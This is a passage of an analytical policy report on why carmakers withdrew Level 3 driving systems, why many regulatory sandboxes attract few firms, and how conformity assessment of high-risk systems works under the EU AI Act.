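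Cross-border use is still causing difficulties more than five years after the regulation took effect. In 2026 the international carmakers' association OICA proposed clarifying the requirements for systems that drivers could activate in several territories. The UN working party on automated vehicles supported an amended version, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for a vote in March 2027.

Germany had the opposite problem, because it changed its traffic law before the matching technical rules existed. Since 2017 the Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the road while a Level 3 system is driving, if they stay alert enough to take over without delay. The system must be able to drive, follow traffic law, recognise when a person needs to take over and give enough warning. But the Act also requires the system either to meet international technical rules that apply in Germany or to have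 an EU exemption. In 2017 no such international rules existed, and Germany could not write its own, because EU law governs the technical requirements for cars.

In April 2021, the government gave parliament the evaluation that the Act required. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) recorded no approved Level 3 vehicle in Germany and, as far as the government knew, no application. The government suggested that this was partly because the UN regulation had been in force for less than three months.

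That explanation is convincing for the ordinary route, but the exemption had been available all along. EU law lets a member state approve new technology that existing rules don't cover, if it can defend the application before a committee of member states. Nobody had tried this for a Level 3 system. The government thought carmakers might have been put off by the time and effort of finishing the technology while officials were still discussing the requirements.

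Japan moved faster, changing its laws in April 2020 with technical specifications that largely matched the UN's. Its transport ministry then approved a Honda car with a Level 3 system for traffic jams under Japanese law, before the UN regulation was in force. According to the German government, Honda announced that sales would begin in March 2021. Mercedes obtained the first approval under the UN regulation later that year, and BMW followed.

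The KBA's count of two approvals covers only Germany, so other carmakers might hold approvals from authorities elsewhere. The regulation requires authorities to notify one another of approvals and refusals, but not to publish them. Of the carmakers S&P Global discusses, only Mercedes and BMW had a Level 3 system on the market. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 system in 2025 because of high cost, complicated validation and limited consumer interest.

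### What buyers got

Mercedes sold its system, Drive Pilot, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. The first version worked at up to 60 km/h. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a later version worked at up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane of a motorway, in normally flowing traffic and behind another vehicle. BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series and the electric i7, at up to 60 km/h. Both systems needed good weather, and neither could be used on an empty motorway at normal German speeds.

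The system cost around €6,000, which was a lot for help in slow traffic. A driver who uses it for 50 hours a year and keeps the car for four years pays €30 for each hour of looking away from the road. Many commuters spend far less time than that in motorway queues, and rain or roadworks can interrupt the system at any moment.

The American version of Drive Pilot was even more limited. It worked only at speeds up to 40 mph (64 km/h) on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, and cost $2,500 a year, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

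Sales figures for the option are not public. KBA statistics show that S-Class registrations fell slightly in 2024 and 2025, but they don't record which cars had Drive Pilot. Germany's Federal Statistical Office has no figures either. The claim that demand was weak therefore rests on the companies' own account.

BMW told the German press that it withdrew its system because customer demand did not justify expensive sensors and computing for a feature with a limited range of use. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged.

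Mercedes has given slightly different reasons in different places. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system of little benefit to customers when a better one would arrive in two or three years. Mercedes also told the trade publication WardsAuto that US regulation was a factor, because it would have had to get a Level 3 system certified state by state.

Mercedes also had trouble with the American company Luminar, which supplied Drive Pilot's laser sensors (lidar). Dnistran reports that Mercedes ended the contract in 2024 because Luminar had not met its terms. Luminar has since gone bankrupt. Mercedes has not named this as a reason for withdrawing the system, and it won approval for the 95 km/h version later that year, so losing the supplier is very unlikely to have been decisive.

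### The Level 2 alternative

Mercedes and BMW both replaced Level 3 with more capable Level 2 systems, which handle more of the journey but leave the driver responsible throughout. BMW's Level 2 system shows how attractive the substitute can be. The figures come from electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* and, for the countries in the left-hand column, from S&P Global.

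| | Personal Pilot L3 | Motorway Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 2 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Hands off the wheel | yes | yes |
| Eyes off the road | yes | no |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450, including some city functions |
| Where drivers may use it | a few countries | 60 countries |

The price on the right is for the smaller iX3, and electrive expected BMW to charge about the same in the 7 Series. The Motorway Assistant can also change lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. On a drive from Munich to Hamburg, it is useful most of the way, whereas Personal Pilot would have worked only in traffic queues.

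Mercedes' replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles city streets as well as motorways, but the driver has to keep both hands on the wheel and watch the road. Mercedes planned to launch it in China first, then across the United States and later in Europe. In the United States, a Level 2 system on sale in all fifty states replaces a Level 3 system that was legal in only two.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, provides a separate approval route for Level 2 systems of this kind, which it calls "driver control assistance systems" (DCAS). It allows hands-free motorway driving and system-initiated lane changes, as long as the car constantly monitors the driver. A carmaker still has to pass tests and obtain type approval. But traffic law everywhere already assumes an attentive driver, so a country that accepts the approval doesn't have to change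 its rules on driver behaviour before people can use the system.

Tesla's system, sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving and formerly as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also Level 2. Because it does more than the standard rules permit, Tesla has taken the more difficult route of using the EU exemption for new technology, which no maker had used for Level 3 by 2021. Under this exemption, one country's authority assesses the system and can approve it provisionally for its own territory. Other countries may then accept that approval, and a committee of member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

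The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, gave Tesla's assisted-driving system preliminary approval in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries have followed, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states, three short of the number required, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. The count is only a rough guide to the vote, because the countries in favour must also represent 65 per cent of the EU's population, and a government that accepts the system at home does not have to vote for it in Brussels.

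In early December 2026, EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software was still undecided. The committee had discussed the application at two meetings without voting, and its next meeting had been postponed from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December. A vote was possible then, according to *Q&A* (2026), a briefing by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety. Germany's transport minister supports quick approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), but the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety changes (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

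An automated lane keeping system may not exceed the speed limit, because at Level 3 the system itself has to obey traffic law. At Level 2, regulators can leave that duty to the driver. Tesla's Level 2 software could exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent. In November, the RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce this margin to 10 per cent, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the reduction lowers the maximum from 150 to 110 km/h.

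Tesla has also complained about the procedure. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which the company pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The bill was small compared with the cost of developing such a system, and Tesla continued to seek approval. It had already built the software for American customers, so each additional country brings in revenue for comparatively little extra work. A company in that position will tolerate a slow and awkward approval process that would deter one with a weaker product.

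### How far were the rules to blame?

Both companies had already completed the original approval procedure, but having to renew the approvals might have played a small part in the withdrawals. Both dropped Level 3 when they updated the models concerned, and the new S-Class has a new central computer and operating system. Keeping the old Level 3 system would have meant adapting it to the new electronics and submitting the changes to the approval authority. Neither company has mentioned this extra work.

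Differences between national traffic laws may be a better explanation. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages concluded from studies and industry statements that the lack of internationally harmonised rules was the biggest obstacle to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, because carmakers could not sell them profitably outside Germany. This is plausible because developing, validating and maintaining the software has high fixed costs, which are harder to recover if only a few countries let drivers use it.

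But the companies withdrew the system in Germany too, where the law had allowed it since 2017 and where they sell many of their large saloons. If German buyers had been enthusiastic, BMW and Mercedes would have had a good reason to keep offering it there while they waited for other countries to allow it. Foreign law made the market smaller, but it doesn't explain why German customers would rather spend €6,000 on something else.

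Most of the hardware cost would remain under any sensible rules. A driver who is reading needs several seconds to take over, and during that time the car must still steer and brake even if a component fails. Mercedes' Level 2 system lacks this full backup, and making it Level 3 would require duplicate steering, braking and power systems, according to WardsAuto. Regulators could shorten the ten-second takeover period or accept a smaller sensor range, but removing the backup would make the car less safe. S&P Global also mentions the maker's greater legal exposure when the system is driving, which adds to the expected cost of each car sold.

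The profit from the best alternative, *A* in the rule for when a firm applies, rose sharply once good Level 2 systems arrived. Suppose that parts and upkeep cost €4,000 for a Level 3 system priced at €6,000, and €450 for a Level 2 system priced at €1,450. These costs are invented for illustration. The carmaker then earns €2,000 per Level 3 buyer and €1,000 per Level 2 buyer, so Level 2 makes more money if it has more than twice as many buyers. That is not hard to reach with a lower price, a higher top speed and 60 countries to sell in.

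Carmakers probably withdrew automated lane keeping mainly because the systems did too little for their price. Differences between national laws made this worse by leaving few customers to share the fixed costs, and the early 60 km/h limit may have led both companies to design for traffic jams. Sales figures would make this judgement firmer, since a company launching a new Level 2 system has some interest in describing the old one as poor value. However, Stellantis gave up before selling a single car with its system, which supports the same explanation.

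Mercedes is now developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, the UN maximum, which would let drivers look away from the road for most of a motorway journey, not only in queues. It is meant to use the Level 2 system's sensors and computer, so Mercedes can spread part of the cost over many more cars. S&P Global also expects cheaper sensors and better computing to make the next Level 3 systems more viable than the first, but it forecasts much faster growth for advanced Level 2 until 2030.

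The new system may not need approval under Regulation No. 157. The UN has drawn up a broader regulation on automated driving systems, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the broader regulation from No. 157. Under either regulation, Mercedes customers will still be able to look away from the road only in countries where traffic law allows it.

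## Why do some regulatory sandboxes attract few firms?

Mercedes-Benz and BMW had to show that a finished system met the rules before they could sell it. A regulatory sandbox is for an earlier stage, when a firm cannot yet show that it meets the rules or isn't sure which rules apply. Entry is usually cheap. Yet most of the sandboxes that American states opened between 2018 and 2021 had admitted no firms by the end of that period. By then, Britain's financial regulator had admitted about 150 firms to its sandbox, and Hong Kong's monetary authority had admitted more than 200.

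### What a firm gets and what it gives in return

A firm in a sandbox can get advice and a limited trial with real customers. It may also get a waiver, which is the regulator's agreement not to apply a particular rule to it during the test. Under some schemes, the regulator also writes an exit report on what the firm did and what resulted.

A waiver can be valuable. In Utah, normally only a doctor may issue a prescription. Doctronic, whose software reviews requests for repeat prescriptions, signed an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that exempts it from professional licensing rules for a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), the software can now renew prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs, but privacy and security law still applies in full.

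Doctronic accepts many conditions in return. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside clinicians and a working group of the state medical board review each clinical proposal, and most applicants have to revise theirs several times. At first, a doctor checks every refill. The company files monthly reports, which the office audits, and must either insure itself against malpractice claims involving AI or set aside money for them. The office publishes the agreement, may end it at any time for any reason, and states that taking part is not an endorsement. A pilot can last three years with two extensions, after which the ordinary rule applies again unless it has changed.

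In the rule for when a firm applies, *B* is what the firm gains from the test, including anything it can later show investors. *A* is the profit it could make without the sandbox, by getting an ordinary licence, launching in another state or asking the regulator a question. *C* includes the staff time spent on applications and reports.

### The American state sandboxes

Arizona opened the first state sandbox in August 2018, for financial technology. *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare* (Nabil 2022) counts the firms that each state had admitted by November 2021. The table adds later information from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Regulatory Sandbox Programs* and other official reports. Few states published the number of applications.

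| Sandbox | Opened or enacted | Applications on record | Firms admitted by November 2021 | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, legal services | 2020 | – | 31 (September) | 48 at the end of 2022; extended to 2027 |
| Hawaii, digital currency | 2020 | – | 16 | closed by 2025 |
| Arizona, financial | 2018 | 15 in the early months | 11 | widened to other innovations |
| West Virginia, financial | 2020 | – | 1 | open in 2025 |
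| Nevada, financial | 2020 | 1 by September 2021, 1 in 2022 | 0 | power to approve lapsed at the end of 2022 |
| Utah, financial | 2019 | – | 0 | repeal in May 2022 |
| Utah, insurance | 2020 | – | 0 | repeal in May 2022 |
| Kentucky, insurance | 2019 | – | 0 | open in 2025 |
| Arizona, property | 2019 | – | 0 | – |
| Wyoming, financial (two) | 2020 | – | 0 | open in 2025 |
| Vermont, insurance | 2020 | – | 0 | closed by 2025 |
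| Florida, financial | 2021 | – | 0 | open in 2025 |
| South Dakota, insurance | 2021 | – | 0 | – |
| West Virginia, insurance | 2021 | – | 0 | open in 2025 |

Eleven of the fifteen sandboxes had admitted nobody. Three of those eleven had opened only that year, so their zeros mean little, but Kentucky's and Utah's had been in law for longer. The higher figures overstate current participation because they are running totals. Arizona admitted six of its first 15 applicants, according to Chamber Business News' *Building sandboxes in the desert*. But by June 2021, Arizona, Florida, Utah's financial sandbox and Wyoming had no firms enrolled, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Relaxed Rules Attract Entrepreneurs to State Sandboxes* (2021).

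Nevada's sandbox is the best documented of those that admitted no firms, because the law required a yearly report on it. Legislators worried about too many entrants, so they capped approvals at three per half-year in 2020 and five per half-year after that. This allowed 26 approvals in all, but no firm received one. The state turned down the first application because the product fell outside the agency's remit. The second applicant wanted to install payment terminals for foreign tourists. According to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry (2023), the form was incomplete, the test would have exceeded the legal limits on money transfers, and the applicant stopped answering. The director's power to approve applications expired on 31 December 2022, and the department described the programme as effectively suspended.

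Utah merged its two empty sandboxes into a general one, open to any industry. By 2023 the general sandbox had two companies, three applicants and one former participant, according to a memo from the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2023). Wyoming's own financial sandboxes had started out empty. Hawaii closed its sandbox, but it had set an end date from the start and had wanted to learn whether digital-currency firms needed a money transmitter's licence.

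The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had two sandboxes, one with three firms and the other with none. In 2022 it judged its innovation programmes ineffective and complained that some participants had publicly claimed benefits it had not given them. It let the larger sandbox expire that September (Nabil 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*).

States have kept passing sandbox laws despite low participation. According to testimony to the Kansas Legislature (2025), sandboxes in fifteen states had around thirty participants in total, though that figure probably leaves out Utah's legal sandbox. That spring, Kansas legislators overrode their governor's veto to create another sandbox. Lee Reiners of Duke University told Pew that financial sandboxes were best understood as "signaling mechanisms" that lawmakers use to show their state is forward-looking. Legislators with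 that aim get most of the benefit when the law passes, whether or not firms join.

Utah's AI sandbox, which dates from 2024, has done better than most, admitting at least seven companies in about two and a half years. Its first agreements were with ElizaChat, for a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers; Dentacor, for help in diagnosing dental conditions; and Doctronic, a prescription service, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. It has since added two more prescription services, Legion Health and August AI, as well as Nolla Health, which treats mild acne, and Expect Fitness, which offers physiotherapy exercises. The number of applicants is not public.

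A Texas law in force since January 2026 provides for an AI sandbox in which private firms may test for up to 36 months without a state licence. But they must submit a detailed application and quarterly reports, paperwork that the law firm Ogletree Deakins calls "meaningful". Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* describes early activity in a separate sandbox for public bodies. It's too early to judge demand for the private sandbox, because appointments to the council that the state's technology department must consult about it were still pending.

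### The British sandbox and the money its firms raised

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, opened its sandbox in 2016. In the first two six-month rounds, it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to run tests, according to its 2017 review. By November 2021, about 150 firms had taken part. Nabil's total of 178 for Britain includes 28 in a "digital sandbox", where firms work with artificial data and get no relief from any rules.

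Interest in the FCA's sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways, is still growing. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 the two services had received more applications than in all of 2025. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of applications involve AI, up from 31 per cent the year before, and that 92 per cent of the firms are new to the services. These figures combine the two services, so they don't show how many firms wanted a live test and how many wanted only advice.

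*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Giulio Cornelli and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements, estimates how the FCA's sandbox affected participating firms. The FCA admitted firms in successive rounds, so the economists could compare firms already in the sandbox with similar firms outside it, including some that entered later. After entering, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital relative to the comparison group, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50 per cent. They also survived longer and obtained more patents.

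The FCA rejected about two-thirds of its early applicants, and the firms it accepted might have attracted more money anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this selection bias, since both groups passed the same screening. But a start-up may apply just when its product is ready, which is also when investors become interested, and no comparison between rounds of entrants fully corrects for that.

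It is also unclear how the sandbox helps firms. The law professor Hilary Allen points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that the economists did not rule out a "stamp of approval" effect, in which investors fund a firm because the regulator picked it, whatever happens in the test. If so, some of the gain may come at the expense of firms that the FCA turned away. The effect would also help to explain why firms apply in London and not in Cheyenne, because only a place in a well-known regulator's sandbox would impress investors.

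### The EU AI Act's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox operating at national level by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was a year earlier, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. A country may share a sandbox with others or join an existing one if its firms get equivalent coverage. The European Commission's AI Office may also open a sandbox for the whole EU, which the law firm CMS expects from 2028.

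In August 2025 Spain had the only operating AI sandbox, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, which Marcelin cites. Five other countries were building one, four had said they would, and sixteen had announced no plans. There was still only one in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Spain's sandbox started with 12 high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for sorting job applicants.

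Twelve systems is a small number for the EU, but it is hardly evidence that firms are staying away, because 26 countries had no sandbox for them to enter. The governments were late but had some excuse, because the Commission did not publish draft rules on how to run the sandboxes until December 2025. Before that, each country had to design its own without knowing whether it would fit the rules. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, including low administrative burdens (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). These principles are only a recommendation, though *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) interprets the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below.

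Under Article 57 of the AI Act, authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the Act during a sandbox test if the participant keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection also covers another authority's rules if that authority supervised the test and gave guidance on them. But the participant remains liable for harm to anyone else. Suppose a start-up meets these conditions while testing a tool for sorting job applications on real candidates, and the tool turns out to have been trained on unsuitable data. The authority can't fine the start-up, but a candidate who was unlawfully rejected can still sue it.

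A firm that tests on the public is liable whether or not it joins a sandbox, so this liability is a weak explanation for non-use, although critics quoted in The Regulatory Review think it may deter developers. The sandbox adds to *L* only if supervision makes mistakes easier to prove. A better criticism is that the protection from fines is worth little. The draft rules admit only systems that are not yet on the market, and the Act does not cover most testing before sale unless it takes place in real-world conditions, so a developer that tests in its own laboratory has no fines to avoid.

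The exit report may be more useful. The firm can use it as evidence in the later conformity assessment, and notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account" to speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent. The report does not certify the system, so an assessor can still find that it falls short. It might save weeks for a firm that needs an outside assessor. A firm that may assess its own system has no outside assessment to speed up, but it could show the report to an authority that later investigated.

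### Which explanations fit the evidence?

Utah comes close to a natural experiment because between 2019 and 2022 it had sandboxes for finance, insurance and legal services, all offering temporary relief from licensing. The finance and insurance sandboxes admitted no firms, while the legal one admitted 31 in little over a year. The most obvious difference is the value of the waiver. State rules bar businesses not owned by lawyers from most legal work, and the Utah Supreme Court, which makes those rules, could lift them itself. The waiver let a company that fills out marriage or immigration forms for customers enter a market that had been closed to it.

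A financial start-up gained much less from a state sandbox, because most American financial regulation is federal. As Nabil explains, a state cannot stop a federal agency from taking action against a firm in the state's sandbox. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not waive other agencies' rules either, and joining its sandbox could draw those agencies' attention to a firm. Britain's FCA and Hong Kong's monetary authority have fewer overlapping agencies. Hawaii's relative success is consistent with this explanation, because its sandbox removed one specific state requirement, the money-transmission licence that a digital-currency firm would otherwise have needed.

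Market size has some effect, but Hawaii's sandbox succeeded in a state with fewer than half as many people as Nevada. States did more damage by adding rules that shrank their markets further. Utah's financial sandbox let firms serve only state residents, and Wyoming required firms to have a physical presence there. In Nevada, the department said its limits on money transfers were so low that they kept out firms whose clients included large banks. RealClearPolicy's *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success* (2022) attributes much of the low participation to strict entry rules, and the successful sandboxes in Arizona and Hawaii did accept firms from elsewhere. But with so few successes, it's hard to separate the effect of open entry from that of a useful waiver.

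The one serious attempt to attract firms by joining several markets together went badly. In 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test in several countries at once, but each applicant had to satisfy every country's criteria. Of the 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test, and there has been no second round. Each additional approval requirement can reduce the number of firms that qualify. If three regulators each accept 60 per cent of applicants and decide independently, only about 22 per cent get through all three.

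Some firms don't apply to a sandbox because talking to its staff gives them what they need. In 2022 three businesses approached the Nevada sandbox with ideas, including a payment system for cannabis shops and a mortgage based on cryptocurrency. Staff put them in touch with state licensing officials to find out whether they could operate without the sandbox, and none of the three applied. The Kansas testimony describes other sandbox offices that have become go-betweens for businesses and regulators. A 2019 report for the United Nations, which Allen cites, concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without live testing. An office like this may be doing useful work even if its sandbox has no participants. But Nevada received only three inquiries that year, so this probably explains only a small part of why its sandbox was empty.

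Nevada's department also observed that a firm might reasonably prefer a permanent licence to a temporary waiver. A successful firm eventually needs the licence anyway, so the sandbox saves it money only if the test is likely to fail or the licence takes a long time to get.

There is less evidence that firms fear disclosure. According to Nevada's report, many prospective applicants seemed unwilling to be regulated at all. But Nevada received almost no applications even though the law kept them confidential, while Utah publishes its AI agreements in full and has still found companies willing to sign them. This suggests that firms will disclose a good deal to a regulator if they get something in return.

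Understaffing explains delays better than it explains a lack of applicants. Nevada's sandbox had no dedicated income except a $500 application fee, so it could not advertise or hire anyone. Its internal working group did not meet in 2022, but that was because there was so little to discuss. In the United Nations report, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated what a sandbox would require. Understaffing matters more in Europe, where a ministry without trained staff cannot open a sandbox. It can also matter once firms apply. The Libertas Institute's *Streamlining Utah's Regulatory Sandbox* complains that Utah's agencies could veto applications to the general sandbox that its director and advisory committee had both recommended. The institute campaigns for sandboxes, but its complaint is plausible because an agency gains little by agreeing to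 a test it has to supervise.

A sandbox can fill quickly when the conditions are right, as in Hong Kong. In August 2026, 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners were due to test 36 uses of AI agents in its sandbox (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*). Banks reveal little extra by joining, because their regulator could already demand most of what a test would show.

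### Is a full sandbox a good one?

Allen objects to judging sandboxes by how many firms join or how well those firms do. Capital raised and patents obtained benefit the participants but don't show whether customers were better off, the financial system became safer or the regulator improved its rules. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not necessarily mean that sandboxes improve overall welfare, since sandboxes cost public money and regulators have other goals.

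Allen also gives reasons to expect sandboxes to do harm. The rules that a sandbox relaxes often exist to protect consumers, and a regulator that has chosen a firm and wants it to succeed may become its "cheerleader". Allen cites research by Doug Sarro, which found that Canadian securities regulators kept using sandbox tools to supervise cryptocurrency platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on unfamiliar risks only after customers had suffered serious losses. Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is already dated because it relies on the mistakes of 2024 models, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Allen's argument about what participation figures can prove does not depend on those examples.

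Defenders of sandboxes argue that regulators learn from them, and that a few participants may be enough. In December 2025, Spain's authority published guidance on complying with the AI Act that drew on the first 12 systems in its sandbox. Utah's AI office says it signs agreements mainly to find out whether a rule needs changing. It has already tightened one of its own tests. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 refills in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 refills before supervision of that group can be eased.

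The change makes statistical sense because a regulator can learn more about a product from one busy company than from twenty companies with a handful of customers each. If the true rate of serious errors is *e*, the chance of seeing none in *n* refills is (1 − *e*)^*n*. After 250 refills without a serious error, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1.2 per cent. But if only ten of those refills were for heart medicines, the regulator can be equally confident only that the error rate for heart medicines is below about 26 per cent.

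A regulator cannot learn much about an industry from a sandbox, because the firms that join are an unusual sample. Allen notes that firms which designed their products to comply from the beginning don't need a sandbox, and firms which deny that the law applies to them don't join. Allen also argues that a regulator could learn much of the same from an advice office, without relaxing any rule. That argument is persuasive for questions about business models, but less so for Utah's prescription refills. There the office wants to know how the software performs when no doctor checks each decision, which nobody can observe while the licensing rule applies. Regulators learn very little from an empty sandbox. Nevada's staff, for example, spent much of 2022 following cryptocurrency news from other states.

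A sandbox's findings also have to lead to lasting changes in the rules. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours Utah's approach, warns that agreements with one company at a time involve too much paperwork to be a lasting solution, and suggests replacing them with waivers for any product that meets a published benchmark. Utah's office must report to the legislature every year and recommend changes to the law. If legislators leave the prescribing rule as it is, Doctronic will lose its exemption when the pilot ends, even if its software has performed well.

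## How much are AI certification schemes used?

If the AI Act classes a company's system as high-risk, the company must still show that the finished system complies with the Act after leaving an EU sandbox. No company has had to do this yet, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most AI certificates that firms hold today are voluntary, and developers of the most capable models have joined arrangements that involve no certificate.

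### Who checks a high-risk system?

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the system is, or performs a safety function in, a product that other EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a lift or a medical device. The second is that the system serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

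Both kinds of system have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 43 determines who checks that they do. The table follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the text as amended in 2026.

| Type of system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
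|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | the maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | a notified body |
| The other seven headings of Annex III | the maker |
| AI in lifts, medical devices, toys and similar products | whoever the law on that product requires |

Under EU law, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses itself. It examines its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as documented. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Outside certificates will be rare for such software however well the regime works, because the law does not require them.

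A company that sells emotion-recognition software to shops faces stricter rules. It may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise a notified body audits its quality management and examines its technical documentation. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

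Under Article 43 of the AI Act, AI in products follows the conformity assessment procedure in each product's own law. Four employees of the German Accreditation Body, which accredits assessors, mapped these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). They found that many include no audit of the maker's quality management, although such an audit is central to the Act's own procedures. A notified body's certificate may therefore mean rather different things for different products.

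They also criticise how the Act decides which products are high-risk. The classification depends on whether the product's own law requires an outside check, and legislators often settled that without AI in mind. For example, the medical device rules require no outside assessment of software made to order to guide one patient's treatment, even if a mistake could kill the patient, so the software is not high-risk under the AI Act by this route. The critics' employer might gain work from wider outside assessment, but the gap follows from the text of the two laws.

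### When a maker decides that its system is not high-risk

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. Under Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the maker has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
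- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. In recruitment, a tool that only puts CVs into a standard format could probably use the exemption, but one that scores applicants by their likely performance could not. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as exempting a component of a larger system only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

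The maker decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in the EU database and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. The maker must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds, so a rejected job applicant or a journalist will find it harder to judge whether the maker's claim is sound.

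In the rule for when a firm applies, the exemption raises *A*, the profit from the best alternative, because a firm that uses it can sell nearly the same product with far less work, though an authority may later disagree that the product is exempt. A small company with a borderline product therefore has a strong reason to redesign it as a "preparatory" tool and leave the final decision to the customer. This may be what legislators wanted, if the customer really does decide. If recruiters simply accept the candidates the tool ranks highest, the redesign removes the paperwork without reducing the risk.

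Makers have also had to plan without settled guidance. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) date from May. Once the rules apply, the number of exemptions in the database will be as informative as the number of conformity assessments. If most recruitment tools are listed as exempt, a low number of assessments will not mean that firms are breaking the law.

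### Dates, standards and notified bodies

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reason given in its preamble is that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

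A system already on the market when the rules start to apply needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Suppose one company begins selling a recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027, and a competitor launches a very similar tool in January 2028. The competitor has to complete a conformity assessment before launching, while the first company can keep selling the same version without one. This gives makers a reason to launch early and then change their systems as little as possible. Systems meant for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030.

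The standards are still mostly missing. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them by April 2025, and it later moved the deadline to August 2026. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described EN 18286 as the first published standard supporting the Act. EN 18286 specifies the quality management system that a maker of high-risk AI needs. It took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

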